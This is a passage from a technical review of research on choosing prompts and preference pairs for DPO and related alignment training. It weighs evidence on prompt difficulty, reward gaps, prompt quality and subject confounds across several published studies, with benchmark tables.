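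The differences are also small enough for noise to matter. Kim and colleagues report some of the same combinations in several tables, and the scores vary. When prompts had five constraints and the chosen response met four and the rejected response one, the model scored 76.56, 78.95 and 79.51 on IFEval in three comparisons. The researchers fixed the amount of data separately for each comparison, so these runs probably had training sets of different sizes. Still, the spread of about three points is larger than the average loss of 1.8 points from training on six constraints instead of four.

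Pairs with the same margin also differ in how informative they are. A rejected response that meets some constraints may meet the one that the chosen response missed, and the pair then trains the model against meeting that constraint. When the margin is three constraints, the rejected response meets none of four, one of five or two of six. If the constraints each response met were random, this would happen in none of the four-constraint pairs, a fifth of the five-constraint pairs and a third of the six-constraint pairs. With a margin of two, the shares would be a quarter, two-fifths and a half. The real shares are probably lower, because a constraint that the chosen response missed is likely to be a difficult one that the rejected response missed too. But harder prompts still produce noisier pairs in this design, and that alone might cause a loss of one or two points.

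The researchers' explanation is that very difficult prompts overwhelm the model and make learning less efficient. They add that these prompts less often produce a usable pair, because the model rarely writes an answer that meets enough constraints. This second effect probably made the six-constraint training set look better than it would in practice. The set could not include a prompt if none of its 64 answers met five constraints, and a developer with a fixed list of prompts would lose that prompt.

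When Kim and colleagues raised the number of answers per prompt from 4 to 64, keeping the number of constraints at five, performance improved up to about 32 answers and then levelled off. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, going from five samples to 20 did not improve performance. Xiao and colleagues used the extra samples to look for a higher-scoring chosen response to prompts that already had a pair. Kim and colleagues instead kept the required scores the same, so extra samples probably let more prompts supply a pair that met the requirement.

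Both teams trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which showed no gap between hard and easier prompts on UltraFeedback but a small gap on prompts where it rarely meets every constraint. This fits the view that the effect depends on how hard the prompts are for the particular model, although the two studies also used different benchmarks and built their pairs differently.

Reinforcement learning may handle hard prompts better than direct preference optimisation, because the model keeps writing new answers as it improves. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) combines several constraints in each training prompt to help models follow instructions they have not seen before. A program rewards the model for the constraints it meets.

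### Evolved prompts

The strongest case for making prompts harder comes from eva, a method that writes new prompts during training. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe it as a game between two players. A "creator" selects the most useful prompts from the current set and writes new ones based on them, while a "solver", the model being trained, learns to give preferred answers. Ye and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on challenging benchmarks. According to a poster for the first version of the paper, *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play*, the method works with any preference loss, including DPO.

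Eva uses a creator to raise the solver's regret rather than difficulty itself, although the method looks like one that keeps making the solver's task harder. Regret is the difference between the reward of the best possible answer and the reward that the solver actually gets. Because the best possible answer is unknown, Eva estimates regret from the sampled answers, roughly by how far the best one scores above the others.

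A prompt's regret may not match its difficulty, and the same is true of its preference variance. In the earlier invented example, the best answers to the dinner-plan prompt and to "Make it better" both score 2 points above their prompt's average, so a creator that used this measure would rate the two prompts as equally useful. A request that no model can fulfil has zero regret, because no answer is better than the solver's.

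Ye and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that training benefits from informative prompts, meaning prompts on which the model can visibly do better than it usually does. Guo and colleagues' work on preference variance also found an advantage for prompts with widely spread rewards. The evolved prompts may well be harder than the originals, since rewriting an instruction tends to add requirements. But they are also new, and the method chooses them to suit the solver's current abilities. Isolating the effect of difficulty would require comparing evolved prompts that have the same estimated regret but different mean rewards.

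Eva also differs from the curriculum that failed for Xiao and colleagues. They fixed the order of the prompts and sampled all the answers before training. Eva reselects prompts as the solver improves, so it can select a prompt that was once too hard to be useful when the solver begins to succeed at it.

### Larger models and off-policy answers

Neither of the two studies that directly compared difficulty levels used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation and explain that larger models were impractical because the study needed many training runs and many generated answers for each evaluation. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published the same comparison on a much larger model. Such a comparison would be a fairer test of the capacity explanation than the existing one, especially if it used two sizes of model from the same family with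 the same fine-tuning.

A more serious gap is that both Xiao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues trained almost entirely on on-policy answers, whereas the original claim was about datasets in which most answers came from other models or from people. The only off-policy test in either study, with Llama-3-70B, changed only the chosen responses, and its two results conflict.

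## Experiments that select pairs by how hard they are to tell apart

Several teams have tested whether models learn more from preference pairs whose two answers are hard to tell apart. They used off-policy answers from public datasets, largely unchanged, and ranked pairs, not prompts, by difficulty. Their papers come up in arguments about hard prompts because they recommend for or against "difficult examples", by which they mean pairs.

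Researchers disagree about whether to train on hard pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (*Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, 2025) advise developers to discard the hardest pairs, while Qi, Xu and Jin (*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, 2025) advise them to train only on the hardest pairs. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, presented at ICLR 2026) favour easier pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026) keep the hard pairs but train on them with a different loss.

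| Study | A pair is hard when | Source of the gap | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | its implicit reward gap is small or negative | models trained with DPO on other pairs from the same dataset | train on the easiest 50–60% |
| Qi and colleagues | its implicit reward gap is small or negative | a separate model that has already been through DPO | train on the hardest 10% |
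| Wibisono and colleagues | its reward gap is small | an oracle, meaning a reward model that stands in for the truth | train on the easiest pairs, of which 20% are often enough |
| Pang and colleagues | its rating gap is small | the ratings that came with the dataset | DPO for most pairs, a supervised loss for the hardest 12% |

### The same gap, opposite advice

Gao and colleagues first measured the order in which models learn preference pairs. During DPO they tracked 300 held-out pairs and recorded each pair's "learned step", the first step after which its implicit reward gap stays above 0.4. At that gap, the policy gives the labelled order a probability of about 0.6. They trained each of four models on ten subsets of the training data, for 40 runs in total, and the order was similar across runs.

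Checking a model after every update is too expensive for a whole dataset, so they use a substitute. They split the dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute its loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeat this with three random splits and average the losses. For a pair that the model has not trained on, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta \hat M)$$

where $\hat M$ is the margin defined earlier, computed with the model trained on the other half. The average losses had a correlation of about 0.93 with the average learned steps.

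This loss falls steadily as the implicit reward gap $\beta \hat M$ grows, from 2.13 at a gap of −2 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at 2. Ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss therefore ranks them from smallest to largest implicit reward gap, and the hardest pairs are those that the model most confidently puts in the wrong order.

Qi and colleagues compute the implicit gap directly, by comparing a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO to the fine-tuned model it started from. They keep the tenth of the pairs with the lowest gaps, the kind of pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. A difference between external and implicit rewards cannot explain this particular conflict, because both teams use implicit rewards, though from different models.

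Qi and colleagues argue for keeping such pairs because of their weight in the DPO gradient. A pair with a gap of 0 has a weight of 0.5 and a pair with a gap of 4 has a weight of about 0.02, so they expect the model to learn more from the first. But those weights are for the model used to measure the gaps. They then train a different model, for which every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the first step. Their argument would apply better to further training of the model used to select the pairs.

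Both teams nevertheless report improvements. Gao and colleagues trained four fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller mixture of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla, a data company. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. Leaving out the hard pairs helped every model on both datasets, while the order made little difference. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 28.9% for Mistral-7B and 25.3% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 12.5% and 15.5% for plain DPO. The paper's abstract reports these gains as "9–16%". The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points.

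Qi and colleagues trained the Tulu 3 fine-tuned model on the hardest tenth of each of four datasets. The resulting models beat those trained on the full datasets in seven of eight comparisons of raw and length-controlled win rates. They also trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better answer. They report that the selected tenth beat the full set in over 67.5% of cases, but their table shows 11 wins in 20. The selected tenth had a higher overall RewardBench score on only one of the four datasets.

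### Wrong labels, near-ties and model size

Some hard pairs are mislabelled. Gao and colleagues print the three hardest pairs for Mistral-7B in the Argilla data. One prompt asks for punctuation in a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen response follows it with a rambling passage about the Alaskan coast. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question. The rejected response is "Yes.", while the chosen response is an excited message about football tickets that doesn't pick an option.

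They accept that some labels are wrong but argue that this is not the main problem. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still fell as the model reached them. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but a large minority could be, because reversing every label when 40% are wrong would leave 60% wrong. When a reward model instead chose which labels to reverse across the whole dataset, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. This is better evidence against the label-noise explanation, though it assumes that the reward model can find the errors.

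Wrong labels are an even greater concern when training uses only the hardest pairs. Qi and colleagues assume in their theory that gaps are zero or positive, and they describe negative gaps as undesirable. But they rank pairs by signed value, so the most negative gaps come first. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues compared, a reward model disagreed with the recorded order in 20–30% of pairs. If the model used to select pairs disagreed as often, every pair in the lowest tenth would have a negative gap, rather than the small gap, zero or positive, that the theory describes.

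One of their results may be an example of this problem. On SHP, a collection of 385,000 human preferences, a reward model trained on the hardest 10% scored 0.706 on RewardBench, while one trained on the hardest 5% scored 0.628. The drop seems more likely to come from wrong labels concentrated among the hardest pairs than from a shortage of data, since 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, and fewer than 8,000 pairs from another dataset were enough for a score of 0.759. Training on a random 5% of SHP would have shown which explanation is right, but they don't report that experiment.

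Wibisono and colleagues instead assume an oracle that gives the true reward gap, so a small gap means that the two answers are about equally good, not that a faulty scorer has confused them. They found that easier pairs consistently gave better results in reward-model training, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Hard pairs therefore seem to give worse results even when their difficulty is measured correctly, as the earlier calculation about small reward gaps would predict.

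Other studies that use external rewards also favour pairs with large reward gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, derive a lower expected error for pairs with larger and more consistent reward differences, and extend the result to DPO. *Less is More* (2025) combines external and implicit rewards to reduce the effect of errors in any single reward model.

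Pang and colleagues ran the simplest direct test. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels by rating gap, drew 5,000 random pairs from each level and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell as the gap shrank, with or without the length correction. They also trained on two sets of 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same rating, high in one set and low in the other. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to below 3% with either set. Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with the high-rated ties and to 3.3% with the low-rated ones, so the models learned very little from the ties.

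Gao and colleagues favour model capacity as the explanation for the harm. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to hard, and estimated the share of the data at which each performed best. That share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. This is a fairer test of capacity than Xiao and colleagues' comparison of Tulu and Llama, because the models come from one family and differ mainly in size. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easier pairs had the clearest advantage in smaller models.

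However, these estimates are rough, because each is the peak of a parabola fitted to scattered scores. Using a larger share of the data also means more updates, so the smaller model may have peaked early because it needed less training rather than because the remaining pairs were too hard for it.

### A supervised loss for the hard pairs

Pang and colleagues argue that the harm comes from using hard pairs with the DPO loss. That loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is more likely when the two responses are similar. A supervised loss avoids it by directly raising the probability of the chosen response.

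The MixDPO method first applies DPO to the easier pairs, starting with the largest rating gaps. It then fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. Compared with plain DPO, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 5.1% to 7.7% for Mistral-7B. On Arena-Hard, though, it lowered Llama's score from 20.4% to 16.6% and left Mistral's almost unchanged.

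To find out whether the hard pairs contributed, the study compared three ways of ending the same training run: continuing with DPO on the hard pairs, stopping before them, and switching to the supervised loss. The switch gave the highest length-controlled win rate. But the supervised loss never uses the rejected response, so the closeness of the two answers makes no difference at this stage. The chosen responses from 7,387 easy pairs might have worked just as well.

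The nearest thing to such a control is a test of noisy ratings that swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below that of plain DPO. This could mean that the chosen responses from the hardest pairs are especially useful, but the swap also returned those pairs to the DPO stage, which could have lowered the win rate by itself.

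The amount of supervised training also matters a lot. Raising the threshold to send about 18,700 pairs to the supervised stage gave a win rate of 6.5%, and sending about 30,700 pairs gave 3.8%. The evidence supports a short supervised stage after DPO, but doesn't establish that its usefulness comes from the hard pairs.

### Budgets, baselines and random choice

The size of the gain from selection depends on the comparison. Gao and colleagues took the plain DPO scores in their headline results for Selective DPO from the paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO. The reported gains of 9 to 16 points therefore include any effect of differences in training settings between the two teams. Their earlier comparison of orderings is more convincing, because they ran both sides themselves, tuned the learning rate for plain DPO and used the same rate for the easy pairs. They report that the hard pairs in UltraFeedback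 lowered win rate by 9.4% across the four models, as judged by a reward model.

Pang and colleagues re-ran Selective DPO with the published losses, using GPT-4.1 as the judge, and did not reproduce its length-controlled gains on either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate was again far above plain DPO's (30.4% against 16.8%), but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower (8.9% against 9.4%). On Mistral-7B, its length-controlled win rate was also lower (3.9% against 5.1%). The re-run may understate the method's performance, since on Llama-3-8B-Instruct it scored 3.3% against 19.5% for plain DPO, which is so low that the training probably failed.

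Qi and colleagues include a random tenth of each dataset as a comparison, to separate the benefit of choosing certain pairs from the effect of using fewer. A comparison with the full dataset alone can't separate the two. The table gives length-controlled win rates. The model scored 2.57 on this measure before DPO.

| Dataset | Full set | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
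| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

Training on a random tenth of the data improved the model by 14 to 17 points, and selecting by gap added only 0.9 to 1.3 more. On Skywork, the random tenth beat the full set. Matching the full set with a small subset, as the easiest 20% of pairs often do, is therefore weak evidence for any selection rule. Selecting by gap beat random choice on all four datasets, which is some evidence that it helps, but each score comes from a single reported run and each gain is about the size of AlpacaEval's usual standard error.

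Training on only a tenth of the data also lowered reasoning scores, a loss that AlpacaEval does not show. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, reward models trained on Skywork scored 0.835 with the full set, 0.634 with a random tenth and 0.614 with the tenth with the smallest gaps.

Qi and colleagues also include Selective DPO as a baseline, and it never beat random choice on the length-controlled measure. But they describe it as looking for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas the original procedure uses no reward model to choose pairs. They also gave it 10% of the data instead of 50%, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too small a share limits training to the simplest pairs and lowers performance. Part of the conflict may therefore come from the share of the data kept, since the easiest half of a dataset can be a good training set even if the easiest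 tenth is too narrow. Nobody seems to have compared the easiest, hardest and random pairs at both 10% and 50% using the same model and the same gaps.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to expect small gains. It studies online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. It compares random choice with active preference learning, which first selects the prompts on which the model is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps, whichever answer has the higher reward. This comparison tests whether selection is worthwhile at all, not whether hard pairs are better.

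The experiments on harmlessness covered 12 combinations of three small models and four judges, with three runs of each. Active selection and random choice each had the higher average win rate in six combinations. Active selection had its largest advantages where the results of the random runs varied widely because some of those runs had collapsed. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice won for all three models, by 3 to 19 points. Each cycle of labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice.

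Even a clear gain in win rate might mean little here, because the judge that labels the training pairs also scores the result. In one run with a weak model, the win rate had risen above 70% by step 500, even though every answer to the 16 test prompts was empty. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested the models on standard benchmarks, where active selection sometimes prevented a collapse but otherwise had no consistent advantage.

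Their result may not carry over fully to public datasets, because online answers come from the current model and receive fresh labels, while an old dataset may contain thousands of wrong labels that are worth removing. They also tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and did not control prompt difficulty.

### From pairs back to prompts

Gao and colleagues' examples show that a pair's rank may depend little on its prompt. In one of the three easiest pairs, the task is to insert missing spaces in a sentence. In one of the three hardest, it is to add punctuation, which is about equally simple. The chosen response in the easy pair is a clean correction and the rejected one is baby talk full of giggles, whereas in the hard pair the clean correction is the rejected response. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels in either pair would probably move it to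 the other end of the ranking without any change to the prompt.

Among harder pairs, the prompt does seem to matter. The examples printed from near the point where Mistral's performance begins to decline include adding a 15-digit number and translating from Japanese into Filipino. Discarding hard pairs can therefore also remove demanding prompts. All four models scored lower on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, with Selective DPO than with plain DPO. Mistral's score fell from 30.4 to 14.5 when the training set included the easiest 50% of pairs, but only to 28.6 with the easiest 60%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of mathematics examples, but also note that the model often gave the right answer in a conversational form that the benchmark does not accept.

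These experiments are most useful to a developer who already has the prompts and several answers to each. UltraFeedback, for example, has four answers per prompt, which makes six possible pairs. Most of the evidence favours choosing two answers that clearly differ in quality. That advice applies equally to easy and hard prompts. It would be a reason to avoid hard prompts only if their answers tended to be closer in quality, which a developer can check by comparing the reward gaps of easy and hard prompts.

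Hard prompts might even score highly under a rule that uses both kinds of gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, point out that external and implicit gaps often lead to contradictory assessments of the same data. They combine the two by measuring how far the model's current implicit gap is from the external one. A pair scores highly if a reward model rates one response clearly above the other and the policy has not yet learned that difference. A hard prompt with a correct answer from a stronger model and a failed attempt from the model in training could easily score highly, whereas a hard prompt with two failed attempts usually would not.

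## Separating difficulty from prompt quality and subject

Hard prompts usually differ from easy ones in more than difficulty. They may also differ in subject and in quality, meaning how clear, specific and complete the instruction is. Either difference could make a set of hard prompts look useful or harmful even if difficulty itself had no effect.

Selecting for difficulty can favour either clear or vague prompts, depending on how difficulty is measured. A request for a Python function that merges overlapping date ranges, handles ranges with no end date and comes with three unit tests would probably strike a judge as both harder and better written than "my dates code is wrong, help". Selecting by judged difficulty would therefore tend to favour clear prompts. Selecting by low answer scores has the opposite bias, because vague requests such as "Make it better" draw low-scoring answers.

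Clear wording could therefore explain a benefit from prompts that a judge calls hard, and vague wording could explain the harm that Xiao and colleagues found from prompts with low mean rewards.

### Quality grades and reward scores

The judge that Djuhera and colleagues used to rate difficulty also graded the quality of every prompt, from very poor to excellent. In four of the five datasets, more than 75% of the prompts were good or excellent. In the fifth, HelpSteer, 35% were average or worse, often because they lacked context or left the user's intent unclear.

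In most of the datasets, both chosen and rejected responses had higher average rewards when the prompt had a higher quality grade. Both also scored higher as judged difficulty rose. Djuhera and colleagues do not report how often prompts labelled hard were also labelled good or excellent, so the two trends could largely be the same trend.

Code-Preference-Pairs did not fit the pattern, because prompts graded "very poor" had unusually high-scoring answers. Many of these prompts lacked information or had contradictory requirements, but the answers made reasonable assumptions or used a dummy example and still worked. A badly written prompt can still produce a good preference pair if whoever answers it can guess what the user wants.

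Djuhera and colleagues call the link between prompt quality and reward the first empirical evidence that poorly written instructions may weaken alignment. But this evidence comes from the answers' reward scores, not from a model trained on them. The gap between the two answers' scores would be more informative, since an equal shift in both scores cancels out in DPO. They argue in a theoretical appendix that better prompts produce larger gaps, but they give no figure for this.

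Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) report numbers in *Instruction Quality Matters* from which the gap can be calculated. They had a language model score 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether the request can be answered, and divided the prompts into three groups by average score. Llama-3-8B then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers.

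| Prompt quality | Best of 16 answers | Worst of 16 answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| Low | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.065 |

The best and worst answers to low-quality prompts both scored lower, so many of these prompts would rank as hard by mean reward. This is the most direct evidence that measured difficulty partly reflects bad wording, although it does not show what share of the hardest quarter is badly worded. The difference between the best and worst answers was slightly larger for low-quality prompts, which contradicts the claim about larger gaps.

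### Maths, code and matching benchmarks

Judged difficulty may also be a proxy for subject, if the judge tends to rate maths and programming prompts as hard. The subject labels in the five-dataset study limit how much of the difficulty ratings this could explain. Maths and programming together make up 37% of ORPO, 29% of TuluDPO, 17% of UltraFeedback and less than 9% of HelpSteer, yet most prompts in each of these datasets are medium or hard. Even if every maths and programming prompt were medium or hard, other subjects would still account for some of the medium and hard prompts in each dataset, and for nearly all of them in HelpSteer.

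The "hard" and "very hard" labels alone could overlap much more closely with subject. Djuhera and colleagues chart difficulty by subject for each dataset, but they conclude from the charts only that medium and hard prompts are the most common.

The subject of the prompts matters because many benchmarks test one subject, and models improve most on the subjects they are trained on. The next table lists the approximate number of maths and programming pairs in each dataset, estimated from its size and subject shares, alongside the gains in points on MATH and HumanEval.

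| Training data | Maths pairs | MATH gain, Llama / Qwen | Programming pairs | HumanEval gain, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 45,600 | 10.6 / 6.9 | 33,800 | 9.3 / 7.8 |
| ORPO | 12,800 | 8.3 / 5.7 | 3,800 | 6.7 / 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,200 | 6.7 / 3.0 | 8,000 | 3.7 / 3.4 |
| HelpSteer | 350 | 2.8 / 1.5 | 560 | 1.2 / 3.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0 | 3.0 / 0.1 | 55,000 | 12.8 / 11.9 |

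For Qwen, the datasets rank in the same order by MATH gain as by number of maths pairs. For Llama, the only exception is a 0.2-point difference between the last two datasets. Total dataset size predicts the gains less well. Code-Preference-Pairs is about five times as large as HelpSteer but did no better on MATH overall. On HumanEval, the two datasets with the most programming pairs gave the best results for both models, though ORPO did better than its 3,800 pairs would suggest.

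Five datasets are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is a reason for caution. If selecting hard prompts also brings in more maths, the extra maths may fully explain a rise in the MATH score. A change of subject would also affect the study's average, because four of its 14 benchmarks test maths or programming.

Selecting prompts by measured difficulty might instead reduce the share of maths and code. Maths and programming answers rarely received very low scores in the June 2025 study. If the same holds for on-policy answers to UltraFeedback, the quarter of prompts with the lowest mean rewards contains relatively little maths and code. Selecting hard prompts would then increase the share of maths in one study and reduce it in the other. Xiao and colleagues do not report the subjects in each quarter.

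### Rewriting the weak prompts

Xiao and colleagues' attempts to rescue their hard prompts left the prompts themselves unchanged. Lee and colleagues rewrote weak prompts instead.

In this method, the model to be trained writes two answers to a prompt, and ArmoRM scores both. If the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o grades the prompt on the seven criteria, explains each grade in one line and uses the grades and explanations to rewrite the prompt. The model then writes two new answers. This can happen up to three times, and the final two answers become the preference pair. The developer keeps every prompt, so the number of pairs stays the same.

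Lee and colleagues applied the method to 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then repeated the Llama experiment with a different rewriter and with different reward models. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO:

| Model and variation | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.90 | 18.78 |
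| Mistral-7B | 12.95 | 14.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, smaller model as rewriter | 17.59 | 19.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, another reward model for the preference labels | 11.71 | 13.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, another reward model throughout | 16.56 | 17.20 |

Rewriting helped in every row, and it also helped in all five cases with SimPO instead of DPO. The gain of 6.9 points in the first row is not typical, since the other four range from 0.6 to 2.2 points. The win rate with the original prompts also varies a lot, from 11.90 in the first row to 17.59 in the third, even though the main change should have been to the rewritten set. The third experiment may have used a different sample of prompts. One or two points is a safer estimate of the gain from rewriting.

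Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Mistral beat GPT-3.5 Turbo more often on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, but its average score from the same judge fell from 5.03 to 4.96. Rewriting prompts during online training raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 to 0.7 points.

Another test of the method used 33,000 pairs from a single subject, medicine, which removes most of the confounding by subject. Accuracy on two medical exams rose by less than one percentage point. On PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, it rose from 19.6% to 25.4%. Both figures are below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing, so the model may simply have become better at answering in the required format.

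#### Did the rewriting change difficulty?

Lee and colleagues did not hold difficulty fixed when they rewrote the prompts, so the prompts might have become easier as well as clearer. They checked this afterwards with the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score, which divides a model's prediction error on an answer when it sees the instruction by its error when it does not. A high score means the instruction helps little in predicting the answer, which the researchers treat as a sign of difficulty. The average rose from 0.642 to 0.682, and they conclude that the rewritten prompts were, if anything, slightly harder.

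However, the rewritten prompts were easier than the originals by measured difficulty. The average score of the worse answer rose from 0.100 to 0.114, and the best and worst of several samples both improved. The IFD score may also be unreliable here, because the rewritten prompts had new answers, which could change the score on their own. Nobody labelled the prompts for judged difficulty before and after rewriting.

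The conflict comes partly from how difficulty is defined. If difficulty means a low mean reward, any prompt rewrite that leads to better answers also lowers difficulty, so no experiment could improve the prompts while keeping their difficulty the same. To separate difficulty from prompt quality, a developer needs a measure of difficulty that depends on the task and not on how well the prompt describes it.

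The rewriting sometimes changed the task too. Human annotators compared 60 prompts with their rewritten versions and judged that 67% had the same intent, 22% a minor shift and 8% a major one. One original prompt asks for a sentence with five synonyms but doesn't give a word, and the rewriter repaired it by supplying "happy". Another asks how to chop vegetables with a corkscrew, and its replacement is about holding a knife safely. Replacing an odd request with an ordinary one in this way makes the dataset easier to answer but narrower.

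Some of the benefit may be unrelated to the seven criteria. When GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once without seeing any grades, the win rate rose from 11.90 to 16.23. With the grades, it rose to 19.54, so more than half of the gain came from rewriting in general. Improvement on any one criterion was also almost uncorrelated with improvement in the answers' rewards (all correlations were below 0.1).

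It is also unclear how much of the dataset the main experiment rewrote. Lee and colleagues say that the threshold marks roughly the top 30% of rewards, which would put at least 70% of the prompts below it, but elsewhere they say that it selects about 30% of the prompts for rewriting. If the higher figure is right, the method rewrites most of a dataset, not just its worst prompts.

A small check with human annotators cannot show whether low-scoring prompts are badly written or just hard. The annotators agreed with the reward model's decision to rewrite or keep a prompt in 77% of 30 cases, but their instructions told them to conclude that a prompt had issues if either answer was poor. An annotator who followed this rule would judge that a clear but very hard prompt had issues whenever the model answered it poorly.

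Still, these experiments suggest that better wording can undo some of the damage attributed to hard prompts. This is hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' view that the model's capacity is the limit, at least for prompts that were originally vague.

### RIP and AIR

Another approach is to use the answers to find and discard weak prompts, as Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *R.I.P.: Better Models by Survival of the Fittest Prompts*. They assume that a bad prompt produces poor answers that vary widely in quality. RIP therefore keeps a prompt if its rejected response is fairly long and has a high reward that is not too far below that of the chosen response. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they reported a length-controlled win rate 9.4 points higher than with unfiltered data.

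RIP is close to a filter for measured difficulty, although it is presented as a filter for prompt quality. It keeps prompts for which even the worst answer has a high reward. The mean reward for these prompts must also be high, so Xiao and colleagues would call them easy. Both teams found that removing low-reward prompts helped, but explained it differently. We cannot tell from either result whether the discarded prompts were too hard or too vague.

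RIP lowered performance when Lee and colleagues used it as a baseline. Llama-3-8B reached 8.63% with the filter, compared with 11.90% on the unfiltered prompts. Dropping the prompts with low rewards gave 9.00%, which also conflicts with Xiao and colleagues' results on the same dataset. Lee and colleagues do not say how many prompts remained after either filter, so the lower scores may come from having too little data.

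Djuhera and colleagues also report that RIP-style filtering fails, but their version keeps the pairs with the widest reward gaps, whereas the original avoids wide gaps. They describe RIP as maximising reward differences. On the single-turn part of HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human preferences, they kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps, and the average score fell by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Keeping every pair in which the chosen response had the higher reward raised the averages by 0.72 and 0.37 points.

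This is evidence against filtering by gap alone, but not against RIP. It is not conclusive even on gaps, because the filter removed 60% of the data and there was no comparison with training on a random 40%. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), discarding the 90% of pairs with the smallest reward differences caused a steep drop on both benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that some harder pairs are worth keeping, though discarding a random 90% could have caused a similar drop.

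The failure of the wide-gap filter seems to contradict the earlier evidence that models learn more from pairs with clearly different answers, but the two findings could both be true. For a given prompt, a wider gap means a clearer comparison. Across a dataset, a wide gap may also be a sign of a vague prompt that sometimes draws a terrible answer, as the slightly larger difference for low-quality prompts in Lee and colleagues' data suggests. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a developer could choose well-separated answers for each prompt without favouring the prompts with the widest gaps.

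*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also favours prompts whose answers receive similar scores. Several language models answer each prompt, and another model scores the answers. For preference pairs, it favours high-scoring responses with a moderate gap between their scores. Djuhera and colleagues point out that the method is practical mainly for building a new dataset, since it requires answers from many models.

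A low spread alone does not show that a prompt is easy, since every model may have failed it. But AIR favours high-scoring responses, so it tends to drop prompts that every model fails. It would also tend to drop a clear, difficult problem that strong models solve and weak ones do not, because the spread would be wide. The remaining prompts are mostly ones that a range of models can answer competently.

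This is the opposite of selecting by preference variance, which favours prompts whose answers differ widely. AIR compares different models, while preference variance compares samples from one model. RIP is harder to reconcile with preference variance because both use answers from the model being trained. High preference variance could reflect a vague prompt or a demanding one that the model sometimes gets right, and the proportion of each may vary between datasets.

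### A crossed experiment

To separate difficulty from quality, a developer would have to vary both at once while keeping the subject fixed. The simplest version has four training sets of equal size, all about one subject:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | clear, easy prompts | clear, hard prompts |
| **Vague** | vague, easy prompts | vague, hard prompts |

If difficulty helps by itself, the hard set should give stronger alignment than the easy set in both rows. If the apparent benefit comes from clear wording, the clear sets should do better than the unclear ones, with no difference between hard and easy. If hard prompts help only when they are clear, the hard set should do better only in the top row. Filtering on one label at a time, as Djuhera and colleagues did with quality, cannot reveal this last pattern.

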